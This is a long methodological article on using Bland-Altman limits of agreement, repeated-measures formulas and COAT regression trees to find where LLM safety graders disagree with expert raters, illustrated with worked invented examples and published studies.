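# Finding where automated graders and human experts disagree on safety ratings: limits of agreement and regression trees

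## Why an overall agreement figure can mislead

A grader, also called an autograder or LLM judge, is a language model prompted to score items against written criteria. An item is normally a prompt and another model's response to it. In a safety evaluation, the grader might score how much harm the response could do, from 0 (none) to 10 (most severe).

Safety evaluations use automated graders because human marking is slow and expensive. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how researchers began to hand the marking to models as the number of evaluations grew. It also warns that some studies suggest graders give higher marks to outputs from their own model family and can favour longer answers or a particular style. These errors do not cancel out as the number of items grows. So before relying on a grader, a team needs to compare its scores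 with a sample of ratings from qualified experts who have not seen those scores.

That comparison usually ends in one or two summary numbers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of graders in medicine and compared those that reported any of three measures:

- Agreement rate is the share of items to which the grader and the expert give the same label.
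- Cohen's kappa is the agreement rate corrected for luck, (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed rate and Pe the rate expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label.
- Correlation is how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line (Pearson) or the same rank order (Spearman), with 1 as the maximum.

Agreement rates ran from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, kappa from 0.59 to 0.88 across 10, and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13. (The review's discussion gives 0.93 as the top kappa, but its study-by-study results stop at 0.88.)

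The choice among these measures matters a good deal. One study in the review had an agreement rate of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59 on the same data, because one category dominated. One category can easily dominate safety data too. If 95 of 100 responses are harmless, a grader that labels everything harmless has an agreement rate of 0.95 and a kappa of 0. Adding more measures does not always help. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which surveys 24 papers, points out that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are identical on yes-or-no labels.

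### Correlation is not agreement

Here are six invented items, scored for severity of harm from 0 to 10.

| Item | Expert | Grader | Grader minus expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| D | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| E | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| F | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The correlation is a perfect 1 because the points lie on a straight line. But suppose the team sends every response that scores 5 or more to a human reviewer. Four responses reach that threshold on the expert's scores but only two do on the grader's, so if the team uses the grader, no reviewer reads C and D.

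The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland made this complaint about medical research in a 1983 article for statisticians. They repeated it for doctors in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986). Their main example compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings, taken on 17 people, mostly fell between 400 and 650 litres per minute and correlated at 0.94. Yet the two meters could differ by nearly 80 litres per minute in either direction, which the paper calls unacceptable for clinical purposes.

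They also showed that correlation depends on how varied the sample is. The correlation was 0.88 among people who scored below 500 on the meter and 0.90 among those above 500, both lower than the 0.94 for the whole sample. The meters can't agree worse in each half of the range than in the whole of it, so the correlations fell because each half is less varied. Safety ratings should behave the same way. A test set that mixes cake recipes with bomb-making instructions will tend to produce a high correlation, even if the grader does badly on borderline responses.

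Graders in other fields already show the gap between the two ideas. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared three models with university instructors on 3,041 answers to computer science questions, marked from 0 to 10. The correlations were nearly equal, at 0.785, 0.813 and 0.815. On average, though, Qwen marked 1.28 points above the instructors, DeepSeek 0.55 below, and Gemini 0.06 above. (A higher mark means a better answer there, so Qwen was the generous one.)

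Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had six graders mark the same German law exam solutions by twelve AI systems. Five of the graders ranked the systems almost exactly as the main grader did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But at a fixed pass mark, the share of solutions that passed ranged from 58% to 88% depending on the grader. Any of the six would do for finding the best system, but safety decisions often require knowing whether a system is good enough, and that answer depends on the grader.

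### Differences and limits of agreement

Bland and Altman's alternative is to work with the differences themselves. For each item, subtract the expert's score from the grader's. With higher scores meaning worse harm, a negative difference means the grader was lenient. Then calculate:

- the bias, d̄, which is the mean of the differences;
- their standard deviation, s = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)], which measures how much they scatter around the bias;
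- the limits of agreement, d̄ − 1.96s and d̄ + 1.96s.

If the differences follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of them should fall between the limits, even if the scores themselves don't follow one.

In the six-item example, the bias is −2 and s is 0, so both limits are −2. The grader is wrong by the same amount every time, and adding 2 to its scores would correct them. A second grader, whose six differences are −3, +2, −1, +3, −2 and +1, has a bias of 0, but its s is 2.37 and its limits are −4.6 and +4.6. Its score for any one response could be more than four points too high or too low, and adding a constant would not help.

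Statistics cannot settle whether a given pair of limits is narrow enough. The team also needs an acceptable difference, which is the largest gap that would not change a decision. Bland and Altman advise fixing it in advance. In their example of two methods for measuring oxygen in the blood, one method read 0.42 percentage points lower on average, and the confidence interval for that bias (0.13 to 0.70) excluded zero. Doctors could still use either method, because the limits of −2.0 and +2.8 were small enough. The breathing meters had a bias of −2.1 litres per minute, which was almost nothing relative to their readings, but they were not interchangeable.

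A Bland-Altman plot displays the results of this calculation. Each item is a point, with the mean of the two scores on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis. Three horizontal lines mark the bias and the two limits. The plot makes it easy to spot a grader that is lenient only on severe responses, or one whose errors widen as the scores rise. The horizontal axis has to be the mean because plotting the difference against the expert's score alone creates a false pattern. If the expert happens to score an item too high, the point moves right and down, and enough of these errors will make the grader look more lenient as harm increases.

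The limits of agreement are estimates, and small samples make them imprecise. The standard error of the bias is s/√n, and that of each limit is about √(3s²/n), or 1.7 times as large. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) applies the method to a sample of 20 from handwritten university exams, marked out of 20. In the order used above, grader minus human, its bias is +0.68 marks, with limits of −0.66 and +2.01. The paper subtracts in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed. By the formula, the 95% confidence interval for each limit extends more than half a mark either way.

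This simple version uses one grader score and one expert score per item; repeated scores need a different calculation. It also assumes that the bias and spread are the same for every item, and there is good reason to doubt that with graders.

### One average over two kinds of item

Suppose a team checks its grader on 100 items, 50 in English and 50 in Portuguese, and finds these differences (the numbers are invented).

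| Items | Bias | Standard deviation | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 English | +0.10 | 0.50 | −0.88 to +1.08 |
| 50 Portuguese | −0.90 | 0.50 | −1.88 to +0.08 |
| All 100 | −0.40 | 0.71 | −1.79 to +0.99 |

The grader is close to the experts in English but lenient by nearly a full point in Portuguese, so the overall bias of −0.40 describes neither language. The overall spread of 0.71 is also wrong, because part of it comes from the gap between the two languages' biases.

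Acting on the overall figure can make the scores worse. Bland and Altman suggest subtracting a consistent bias from the new method's measurements, which here would mean adding 0.40 to every grader score. The Portuguese scores would still be half a point too low, and the English scores, which were fine, would now be half a point too high. The overall figure could also lead the team to reject a grader that is partly usable. If the acceptable difference were 1.25 points, the overall limits would exceed it, and the team might drop the grader altogether when it could have kept it for English.

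A difference in spread is harder to notice. Imagine another 100 items, half of them short responses and half long, with a bias of −0.40 in both halves but a standard deviation of 0.30 for the short responses and 1.20 for the long ones. Comparing averages would not reveal this difference. The overall limits are −2.11 and +1.31, but the correct limits are −0.99 and +0.19 for short responses and −2.75 and +1.95 for long ones. About 15% of the differences for long responses would fall outside the overall limits, instead of the 5% the team expects.

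Real graders vary like this. DeepSeek's overall bias of −0.55 in the computer science course was an average over topics. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepSeek marked software architecture questions 1.16 points too low and questions on Spring Boot, a programming framework, 0.32 points too high. One model in the healthcare review had a kappa of 0.78 when checking ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 for concepts the researchers had altered.

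In the law exams, bias and spread both differed between solutions by people and solutions by AI systems. Nagl and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks, out of 100, with the average of three human reviewers. On 30 solutions by people, half of them written with AI help, its marks averaged 6.82 points too high, with a standard deviation of 15.25. On 15 solutions by AI systems, they averaged 18.17 points too high, with a standard deviation of 8.40. The 11-point difference in bias is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The difference in spread is less certain because there were only 15 AI solutions. The pooled bias of about +10.6 doesn't show that the grader marked AI solutions more generously and more consistently.

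Grouping items by how much the human raters disagreed can give misleading results. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this for commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in code. On nearly half of the messages, the six human scores spanned two points or more, and agreement among the raters was 0.24 to 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Where the scores spanned a single point, it was 0.76 to 0.83. Some of that drop is automatic, because the messages were selected for disagreement. Grouping this way can also make the grader look better than it is. On contested summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo seemed to do better than a human rater, but a human put through the same procedure in its place showed the same apparent advantage. It is safer to form groups from things recorded about the item, such as its language or length,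 than from the ratings themselves.

### Letting a tree find the groups

The disagreement in the language example was easy to find because somebody thought to check language. A safety dataset may record topic, length, source model and a dozen other characteristics (covariates), and disagreement may depend on a combination of them. Checking every group by hand takes a long time and will turn up some large gaps between grader and experts by chance.

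A regression tree automates the search. It starts with all the items, finds the covariate and cut-off that best separate items with different outcomes, and splits the items there. It then repeats this within each group until no further split separates the outcomes well enough. The resulting subgroups have plain descriptions, such as "Portuguese, over 400 words".

An ordinary tree grown on the differences compares their averages. It could separate English from Portuguese, but it would have no basis for separating short responses from long ones, where only the spread changes. In *Tree models for covariate-dependent method agreement with repeated measurements in clinical research*, Karapetyan, Zeileis and colleagues (2026) instead grow a conditional method agreement tree, or COAT, on the bias and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) together. Each subgroup at the end of a branch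 gets its own bias and limits of agreement. In their simulations, an ordinary tree failed completely when only the variance differed between groups, while COAT detected the difference more often as the sample grew. COAT loses some power when only the bias differs, because it tests for differences in bias and variance together. An earlier paper from 2025 covered one measurement per method, and the 2026 version handles repeated measurements.

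COAT comes from clinical research, and its worked example compares two ways of measuring how much blood the heart pumps. Searches of preprints and the web found no published study that applies it to language-model graders, but they did not cover medical databases. The closest study, *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), grouped search queries by meaning and drew separate Bland-Altman plots for GPT-4o's relevance scores. The bias was larger and the limits wider for queries in dense clusters than for other queries. A COAT tree would look for the same kind of difference, but it would choose the groups by where agreement changes instead of by clustering. For now, the case for using COAT on safety ratings rests on its formulas, simulations with invented data, and studies of exams and search results like the ones above.

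## Setting up the ratings to be compared

Before anyone scores a response, a team has to decide whose judgement the grader should match, what counts as one item, how many ratings to collect, who gives them, and how large a gap between grader and expert ratings it can accept. These choices can change the limits of agreement substantially even when the grader stays the same, and most are hard to undo afterwards.

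### Whose judgement the grader should match

Experts disagree with each other, so "agreement with experts" can mean several things. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

A team can aim for agreement with one named expert, such as the clinical lead who has the final say, or with the mean of a fixed panel. It can also aim for agreement with any single expert from a wider population, which makes sense if the grader will do a job that any qualified reviewer could do.

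Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, on average over many experts, the grader has no bias, and that four independent things make its score differ from an expert's:

- The true gap between the grader and the experts varies from item to item (the item-by-method variance, here 0.64).
- The grader's score varies from run to run (0.36).
- Some experts are lastingly stricter than others, which is called rater severity (0.25).
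- Each expert's scores also scatter for other reasons (0.75).

| Target | Total variance | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One named expert, who scores 0.5 above the average expert | 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.75 = 1.75 | −3.09 to +2.09 |
| Mean of a fixed panel of three, whose severities cancel out | 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.75/3 = 1.25 | −2.19 to +2.19 |
| Any one expert from the population | 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2.00 | −2.77 to +2.77 |

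Every row uses the same grader. With an acceptable difference of 2.5 points, it would pass against the panel's mean and fail against the other two targets. A named expert's severity shifts the bias. When the expert is picked at random, differences in severity between experts add to the spread instead. Averaging the panel's ratings removes much of the experts' scatter.

If one reviewer normally reads each response, the limits of agreement should describe one reviewer rather than the panel's mean. There is a good argument for the mean, since it seems unfair to count the experts' scatter against the grader if that scatter is mostly error. But Bland and Altman (2007), in *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual*, warn that limits calculated from averages are too narrow for single measurements. They recommend averaging only when the usual measurement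 is itself an average of that many observations. *An Extension of the Bland–Altman Plot* similarly says that studies with several raters usually aim for a single rating to be enough, no matter who gave it.

The quality of the population target depends on the sample of experts. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. All six clinicians worked for the same company, so their ratings may vary less than those of clinicians in general. The choice of target made little difference to the grader's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus and 0.80 with the psychologist on each panel. Alpha was 0.76 when the researchers counted the grader as one more rater, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians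 alone. The three clinicians on each panel were unanimous on three quarters of the ratings, which limited how much the targets could differ.

The target also determines the right human benchmark. A consensus is an easier target than one colleague, so a grader scored against a consensus should be compared with humans scored the same way. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to mark answers as correct or incorrect. The best grader agreed with the ten-physician consensus at a kappa of 0.69, which was above the average of 0.61 between pairs of physicians but below the average of 0.71 between each physician and the consensus of the other nine. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns about the same mismatched comparison. On one of its measures of emotional support, two experts agreed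 with each other at 0.40, while one grader agreed with their mean at 0.65. On three software benchmarks, He and colleagues also held out one human at a time, and the best grader from each original study fell below the human baseline overall.

Limits of agreement need the same care. *On Jones et al.'s method for extending Bland-Altman plots* (Christensen, Borgbjerg and colleagues, 2020) gives limits for one observer's difference from the mean of b observers: ±1.96√[(b − 1)/b × (σ_B² + σ_E²)], where σ_B² is the variance in severity and σ_E² is the remaining variance. For three experts and the numbers above, the limits are ±1.60. They make the experts appear to agree a little more closely than they do, because each expert's own score is part of the mean. Comparing each expert with the mean of the other two gives ±2.40.

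### What counts as an item and what counts as a repeat

A replicate is one of several ratings of the same item by the same method. Bland and Altman call replicates unpaired if the item's true value stays fixed across the repeated ratings. They call them paired if the true value changes and each rating by one method has a matching rating by the other method of the item in the same state.

A saved response doesn't change, so repeated ratings of it are unpaired. The grader's third run doesn't correspond to any particular expert's score, and the number of ratings can differ between the grader and the experts. When a conversation is scored turn by turn, the ratings are paired, because the harm may rise or fall between turns. The grader's score for turn 4 belongs with the expert's score for turn 4, so both must score the same turns. *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures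 data* (Parker, Scott and colleagues, 2020) uses a clinical example of paired measurements. Patients with lung disease wore several breathing monitors at once while they sat, walked, swept and climbed stairs, and the researchers compared readings taken at the same moment.

Treating paired data as unpaired counts real change as noise. Bland and Altman analysed 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients both ways and got limits of agreement of −1.3 to +2.5 with the pairing and −1.5 to +2.7 without it. The two results were close because the patients' hearts changed little during the measurements. A conversation that moves from homework to self-harm would change far more, so ignoring the pairing could make the limits much too wide.

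A team can also give each conversation a single score, which makes the whole conversation the item and leaves its ratings unpaired. Scoring several criteria per conversation does not increase the number of conversations. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked their grader on 30 simulated chats with teenagers, which yielded 658 combinations of conversation and criterion. Most of these concerned only whether a criterion applied, and just 58 went into the agreement figure for how well the chatbot had responded. Bland and Altman mention a more extreme case from medicine, a comparison with 2,390 observations from 7 patients.

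Freshly generated answers to the same prompt are new items. One answer may be more harmful than the next, so a team that treated them as replicates would blame the grader for the chatbot's variation. (Answers to one prompt still have a lot in common, which causes trouble of its own.)

For the grader, a replicate is a new call with the same model, prompt and settings. Rewording the prompt instead measures how much the verdicts depend on its wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed the difference in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, using graders that choose between two responses. When they lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0, one grader's repeated verdicts became almost perfectly consistent but depended nearly five times as much on the wording of the prompt. Repeated runs of one prompt would have shown only the improved consistency.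 The replicates should therefore use the exact prompt and temperature that the team plans to use in practice.

### How many runs and how many experts

One grader run per item is enough to estimate the overall limits, because the differences already include that run's noise. In the formula that Karapetyan and colleagues use for unpaired ratings, the correction for a method's noise is multiplied by 1 − 1/m when every item has m ratings by that method, so the correction is zero when each item has one rating.

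The team can't tell from a single run where the disagreement comes from. The within-item variance is how much one method's ratings of the same item vary. Its formula divides by m − 1, where m is the number of those ratings, so each method needs at least two ratings per item. The team needs this estimate because each source of disagreement has a different remedy. Averaging several runs reduces the grader's noise but not the item-by-method variance. In the invented example, averaging five runs would narrow the limits of agreement for a single expert only from ±2.77 to ±2.56. Clearer scoring criteria might help more, because the experts' scatter and the item-by-method variance are larger sources of disagreement in that example.

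How much a grader's scores vary between runs depends on the task and the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models scored fixed responses 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. The standard deviation within a question was about 0.60, so a single score could be a point off the grader's average. In *ListQA* (2026), a grader that checked factual lists gave 86% to 90% of answers the same score in all five runs. Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs. When comparing two responses in Yagubyan's study, one model still departed from its usual verdict 7.9% of the time at that setting, compared with 13.9% at a higher temperature. Rerunning the grader on a small batch first can help in choosing the number of runs.

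Expert ratings cost far more, and the number of experts matters as well as the number of ratings. Christensen and colleagues point out that adding subjects alone won't make their limits of agreement precise; the study needs more observers. Suppose six experts' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the team knew each expert's severity exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation would run from 0.31 to 1.23. With twelve experts, it would run from 0.35 to 0.85. So a team learns more about experts in general from 300 ratings by twelve people than from 300 ratings by six.

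### Who rates what

If every expert rates every item, the team can compare any two experts on the same items and estimate each expert's severity directly. Christensen and colleagues' formulas assume this design. It requires many ratings, such as 1,200 for twelve experts and 100 items.

Assigning experts at random requires fewer ratings. If three of the twelve experts rate each item, the team needs only 300 ratings, and chance spreads strict and lenient experts across all kinds of items. Differences in severity then behave much like extra scatter. Bentley and colleagues used a version of this with a fixed mix of skills, in which a rotating panel of one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation.

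Philipp and colleagues combined the two designs. All ten physicians rated a random core of 200 question sets, and two of nine rated each of the other 3,600. The core shows how the physicians differ, and the rest covers more questions. When the first two ratings left an answer unresolved, the tenth physician rated it too. Adding a rating this way is reasonable for settling labels, but it would distort limits of agreement. A third score tends to lower the estimated variance where the first two experts happen to be unusually far apart, but answers on which they happen to agree get no third score that could raise it. For limits of agreement, it is better to fix the number of ratings per item in advance.

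The third possibility is to assign items by specialty, so that chemists rate chemistry and clinicians rate self-harm. Each item then gets a knowledgeable rater, but if the clinicians are stricter than the other experts, the regression tree can make their strictness look like a problem with the grader on self-harm. Where only specialists can judge, several of them should cover each topic, and some items should go to everyone who can sensibly rate them.

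An alternative is to let experts abstain, as Philipp and colleagues did when physicians lacked the expertise to judge. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of ratings for the easiest questions and 13.7% for the hardest, while the two best graders never abstained. Dropping those ratings would bias the comparison towards easy items, so the team should record each abstention and pass the item to another expert.

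### Setting the acceptable difference

If both limits of agreement fall within the acceptable difference, the team can use the grader in place of the expert. Parker and colleagues note that the method is statistically valid even if the team chooses the acceptable difference after seeing the data. But a team that has just seen limits of ±2.3 will be tempted to call 2.5 acceptable.

The acceptable difference between automated and expert scores should depend on the decision the scores inform and which mistakes the team most needs to avoid. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots in the role of counsellor, counts a severity of 2 or more as harmful on a scale that runs up to 5. A one-point error therefore changes the verdict between 1 and 2, but not between 4 and 5.

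The team in the earlier example sends every response that the grader scores 5 or higher to a human reviewer. Suppose it decides that the reviewer must see every response an expert would score 7 or higher, and none that an expert would score below 3. The grader can then be up to 2 points too low or too high without breaking either rule, so the acceptable difference is 2. The team accepts that responses an expert would score at least 3 but below 7 may or may not reach the reviewer.

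A grader that passes this test will still make some errors. If the bias is zero and the limits are exactly ±2, the grader will score about one response in 40 more than 2 points below the expert's rating. A team that finds this too many can use 99% limits (2.58 standard deviations instead of 1.96) or start human review at a score of 4.

### Blind ratings and a suitable sample

Experts who see the grader's score may adjust their own towards it, which would make the limits too narrow. In Mock and colleagues' study, three clinicians reviewed each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it, which model had graded it, or what the other clinicians thought. They scored it before seeing the grader's result, then recorded whether they agreed with that result. Only the earlier scores are independent enough for limits of agreement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) did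 not show its nine human raters the grader's scores at any point.

The experts and the grader should work from the same material and criteria, or the differences between their ratings will partly reflect their instructions. Bentley and colleagues gave the grader the same questions and guidance as the clinicians, and also gave the clinicians general feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Feedback helps people apply the criteria consistently, but it may make their ratings more alike than those of experts outside the study, which matters if the study is meant to represent a wider population of experts.

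The items should resemble the ones the grader will score in practice. In the breathing study, the researchers chose activities to represent daily life. This is often harder for safety teams, because harmful responses are rare and a random sample may contain almost none. They usually over-sample risky items and record how often each kind was selected.

For example, suppose 5% of real traffic concerns dangerous topics, but the team makes them half of its sample. If the bias is −1.5 on those topics and zero elsewhere, the sample's overall bias is −0.75. Weighting the topics by their share of real traffic gives −0.075. The team needs to weight the variance too. Philipp and colleagues deliberately drew 80% of their questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, and they state that their results do not estimate performance on the full pool.

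Over-sampling is safest when it is based on something recorded beforehand, such as topic. If the team picks responses because the grader scored them highly, some will be included only because they happened to score high on that run, and the grader will look too harsh. Fresh runs remove this chance effect, but the sample will still favour responses that the grader consistently overrates.

### The example used from here on

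The next calculations use invented data. A company runs a filter that flags chatbot answers on dangerous topics and wants a grader to decide which flagged answers a person should read. The company draws 100 flagged answers at random and makes the following choices.

| Choice | In the example |
|---|---|
| Item | One saved answer, each to a different prompt |
| Scale | Severity of harm, from 0 (none) to 10 (most severe) |
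| Grader ratings | Five runs per answer, with the same model, prompt and settings |
| Expert ratings | Three per answer, from different people |
| Assignment | Three experts drawn at random for each answer from a pool of twelve, so that each rates 25 |
| Replicates | Unpaired, because the answers do not change |
| Target | One grader run against one expert from the population that the pool represents |
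| Acceptable difference | 2 points in either direction, from the rule that sends scores of 5 or more to a reviewer |
| Blinding | Experts see neither the grader's scores nor each other's |

This gives 500 grader scores and 300 expert scores, but still only 100 items. The company also records each answer's language, topic and length before anyone rates it, so that it can later use a tree to look for kinds of answer on which the grader and the experts disagree more.

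## Calculating limits of agreement from repeated ratings

The simple formula for limits of agreement needs one difference per item, but the company has five grader scores and three expert scores for each of its 100 answers. For each answer, it could subtract the average expert score from the average grader score, which gives 100 differences. Or it could subtract each expert score from each grader score for the same answer, which gives 15 differences per answer and 1,500 in all. Both shortcuts usually make the limits too narrow.

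Averaging removes noise that belongs in the company's limits, because its target is one grader run against one expert.

Pooling treats 15 differences from one answer as if they came from 15 answers. If the grader misjudges that answer, all 15 differences reflect the same mistake, so the sample varies less than one of the same size drawn from separate answers. With n items and m differences per item, pooling multiplies the item-to-item part of the variance by m(n − 1)/(nm − 1), which is less than 1 whenever items have more than one difference. For the company, the factor is 0.99, so the limits would barely change. With seven items and hundreds of differences per item, it would be about 0.86.

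Bland and Altman give one formula for unpaired replicates and another for paired replicates, and both avoid these problems. *A scoping review of statistical methods for the analysis of method comparison studies* (Brousseau, Ivankovic and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 publications about repeated measurements. Eighteen reported the standard limits, based on single pairs or averages, and eleven reported Bland and Altman's adjusted limits. The review recommends either the adjusted limits or limits from a mixed-effects model, which estimates the separate sources of variance together.

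### Repeated ratings of an unchanged item

The company's ratings are unpaired. Suppose the grader scores one answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4, and three experts score it 4, 6 and 5. The grader's mean is 4.2 and the experts' mean is 5.0, a difference of −0.8. The variance is 0.20 for the grader's scores and 1.00 for the experts'.

After doing this for every answer, the company has what it needs:

- n is the number of items.
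- m_G and m_E are the numbers of grader and expert ratings per item, here 5 and 3.
- ȳᵢ is the grader's mean minus the experts' mean for item i.
- d̄ = Σȳᵢ / n is the bias.
- s_M² = Σ(ȳᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) is the variance of the item mean differences.
- s_G² and s_E² are the within-item variances of the grader and the experts, averaged over the items.

The variance of a single difference is

s² = s_M² + (1 − 1/m_G) s_G² + (1 − 1/m_E) s_E²

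and the limits of agreement are d̄ − 1.96s and d̄ + 1.96s. If the number of ratings varies between items, the average of 1/m_G over the items replaces 1/m_G, and likewise for m_E.

Bland sets out the reasoning in *Correction to section "Measuring agreement using repeated measurements" in Bland and Altman*. Each score contains the item's true value, which cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the item-by-method variance (σ_I²) and the noise of the two methods (σ_G² and σ_E²):

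- For single ratings, the variance of the difference is σ_I² + σ_G² + σ_E².
- For averages, it is σ_I² + σ_G²/m_G + σ_E²/m_E.

The two correction terms in the formula add back exactly the noise that averaging removed.

The within-item variance in this formula is easy to confuse with the variance of the differences between repeated readings. With two ratings per method, the formula adds half of each method's within-item variance. Bland and Altman's 1986 paper instead added a quarter of the variance of the differences, and got a standard deviation of 37.7 for the two breathing meters. Bland's correction page changes the quarter to a half, which gives 41.6. But the difference between two readings has twice the variance of one reading, so a quarter of the variance of the differences equals half of the within-item variance, and the original 37.7 was right for the quantities the paper used.

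The formula also assumes that the within-item variance is the same for every item. Bland and Altman check this by plotting each item's standard deviation against its mean, separately for each method. Expert ratings raise a further doubt, because ratings from different people are not really repeats of one measurement.

### Matched ratings of a changing item

For paired ratings, such as turn-by-turn scores of a conversation, the calculation starts from the difference within each pair:

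- yᵢⱼ is the grader's score minus the expert's for pair j of item i.
- mᵢ is the number of pairs for item i, and N = Σmᵢ is the total number of pairs.
- ȳᵢ is the mean difference for item i.
- d̄ = Σmᵢȳᵢ / N is the bias, which is the same as the plain mean of all N differences.
- W = ΣΣ(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (N − n) measures how much the differences vary within an item.
- B = Σmᵢ(ȳᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) measures how much the mean differences vary between items.
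- k = (N² − Σmᵢ²) / [(n − 1)N] is a kind of average number of pairs per item. If every item has m pairs, k equals m.

The variance of a single difference is

s² = W + (B − W)/k

and the limits are again d̄ ± 1.96s. W covers variation from turn to turn within a conversation, and (B − W)/k covers variation from one conversation to another. If B happens to be smaller than W, the data show no sign that conversations differ, and the usual practice is to set that part to zero.

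Two published versions of this formula are wrong. Bland and Altman's 1999 paper multiplies by k instead of dividing, an error they corrected in 2007. In the medical example below, multiplying gives limits of about −8.2 to +9.4 instead of −1.3 to +2.5. Karapetyan and colleagues' version divides by k but leaves mᵢ out of B, which gives limits of about −0.5 to +1.7 on the same example, much too narrow. A team that plans to use COAT on paired ratings should check its software by running it on data with known limits.

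The formula assumes that the differences within an item are independent. When Bland and Altman plotted their heart data in order of measurement, the differences drifted over time in some patients. They could not tell whether this had affected the within-patient variance. Ratings of turns within a conversation may well have the same problem, since a grader that misreads one turn will often misread the next.

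### One set of data, four sets of limits

The heart data show how much the choice of calculation matters. Researchers measured ejection fraction, which indicates how well the heart pumps, in 12 patients using two methods. RV uses a radioactive tracer and IC uses electrical impedance. Each patient had three to six pairs of readings, 60 pairs in all, and the readings ranged from about 2 to 8. Differences are RV minus IC.

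For the paired calculation, B is 4.209, W is 0.171 and k is 4.98. The variation between patients is therefore (4.209 − 0.171)/4.98 = 0.811. Adding W gives a variance of 0.981 and a standard deviation of 0.991.

For the unpaired calculation, the variance of the patients' mean differences is 0.913, and the within-patient variances are 0.107 for RV and 0.138 for IC. The multiplier, which depends on the numbers of readings, is 0.790. The total is 0.913 + 0.790 × (0.107 + 0.138) = 1.106, and its square root is 1.052.

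| Calculation | Centre | Standard deviation | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired formula | 0.602 | 0.991 | −1.34 to +2.54 |
| Unpaired formula | 0.602 | 1.052 | −1.46 to +2.66 |
| All 60 pairs pooled | 0.602 | 0.961 | −1.28 to +2.49 |
| Averages for 12 patients | 0.709 | 0.955 | −1.16 to +2.58 |

In the patient data, pooling and averaging both gave slightly smaller standard deviations than the proper formulas. The difference between the two measurement methods varied widely between patients, but repeated readings on the same patient were similar, so averaging removed little noise. Repeated safety ratings are likely to vary more because experts often disagree about the same response.

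The limits in the table also have two different centres. The paired formula uses the mean of all 60 differences, 0.602, which gives more weight to patients with more readings. Bland and Altman use the same mean for their unpaired limits. The formula that Karapetyan and colleagues use for unpaired ratings weights every patient equally, which gives a bias of 0.709. *Bland-Altman plot with multiple measurements per subject*, a manual page for the statistical software MedCalc, also weights patients equally and reports limits of −1.35 to +2.77 for these data.

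Equal weights make more sense for safety ratings. If a team collects extra ratings for answers it finds difficult, those answers shouldn't count for more in the bias. When every item has the same number of ratings, as in the company's data, the two centres are identical.

The table of readings in the 2007 paper lists three pairs under the wrong patient, so readers who use it to test their own code will get slightly different results.

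### The company's limits

The company's 100 answers give these results (the numbers are invented):

- The bias is −0.40, so the grader is slightly lenient.
- The variance of the item mean differences is 1.20.
- The within-item variance is 0.10 for the grader and 1.50 for the experts.

The unpaired formula gives

s² = 1.20 + (4/5 × 0.10) + (2/3 × 1.50) = 1.20 + 0.08 + 1.00 = 2.28

so s is 1.51 and the limits of agreement are −3.36 to +2.56. A single grader run could score an answer more than three points below an expert. The company had set an acceptable difference of 2 points, so the grader fails.

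Averaging the repeated ratings first would have left out the 0.08 and the 1.00. The limits would have been −2.55 to +1.75, and about 15% of single differences would fall outside them instead of 5%. A company that accepts differences of up to 2.6 points would have approved the grader based on those limits, when it should have rejected it based on the correct ones.

Pooling all 1,500 pairs gives limits of −3.35 to +2.55, which are almost exactly right because there are many answers and each has the same number of ratings. Pooling introduces more error into the estimate of how precise the limits are.

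### A study that averaged its reviewers

Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, compared three automated graders with human reviewers on 160 research abstracts submitted to a children's hospital's research meeting. Two reviewers, randomly assigned from a group of fourteen directors and senior researchers, scored each abstract. The reviewers and the models rated abstracts from 1 to 5 on the same seven criteria, and the study averaged these ratings into an overall score. Higher scores mean better abstracts, so a positive bias means that a model graded more generously than the reviewers.

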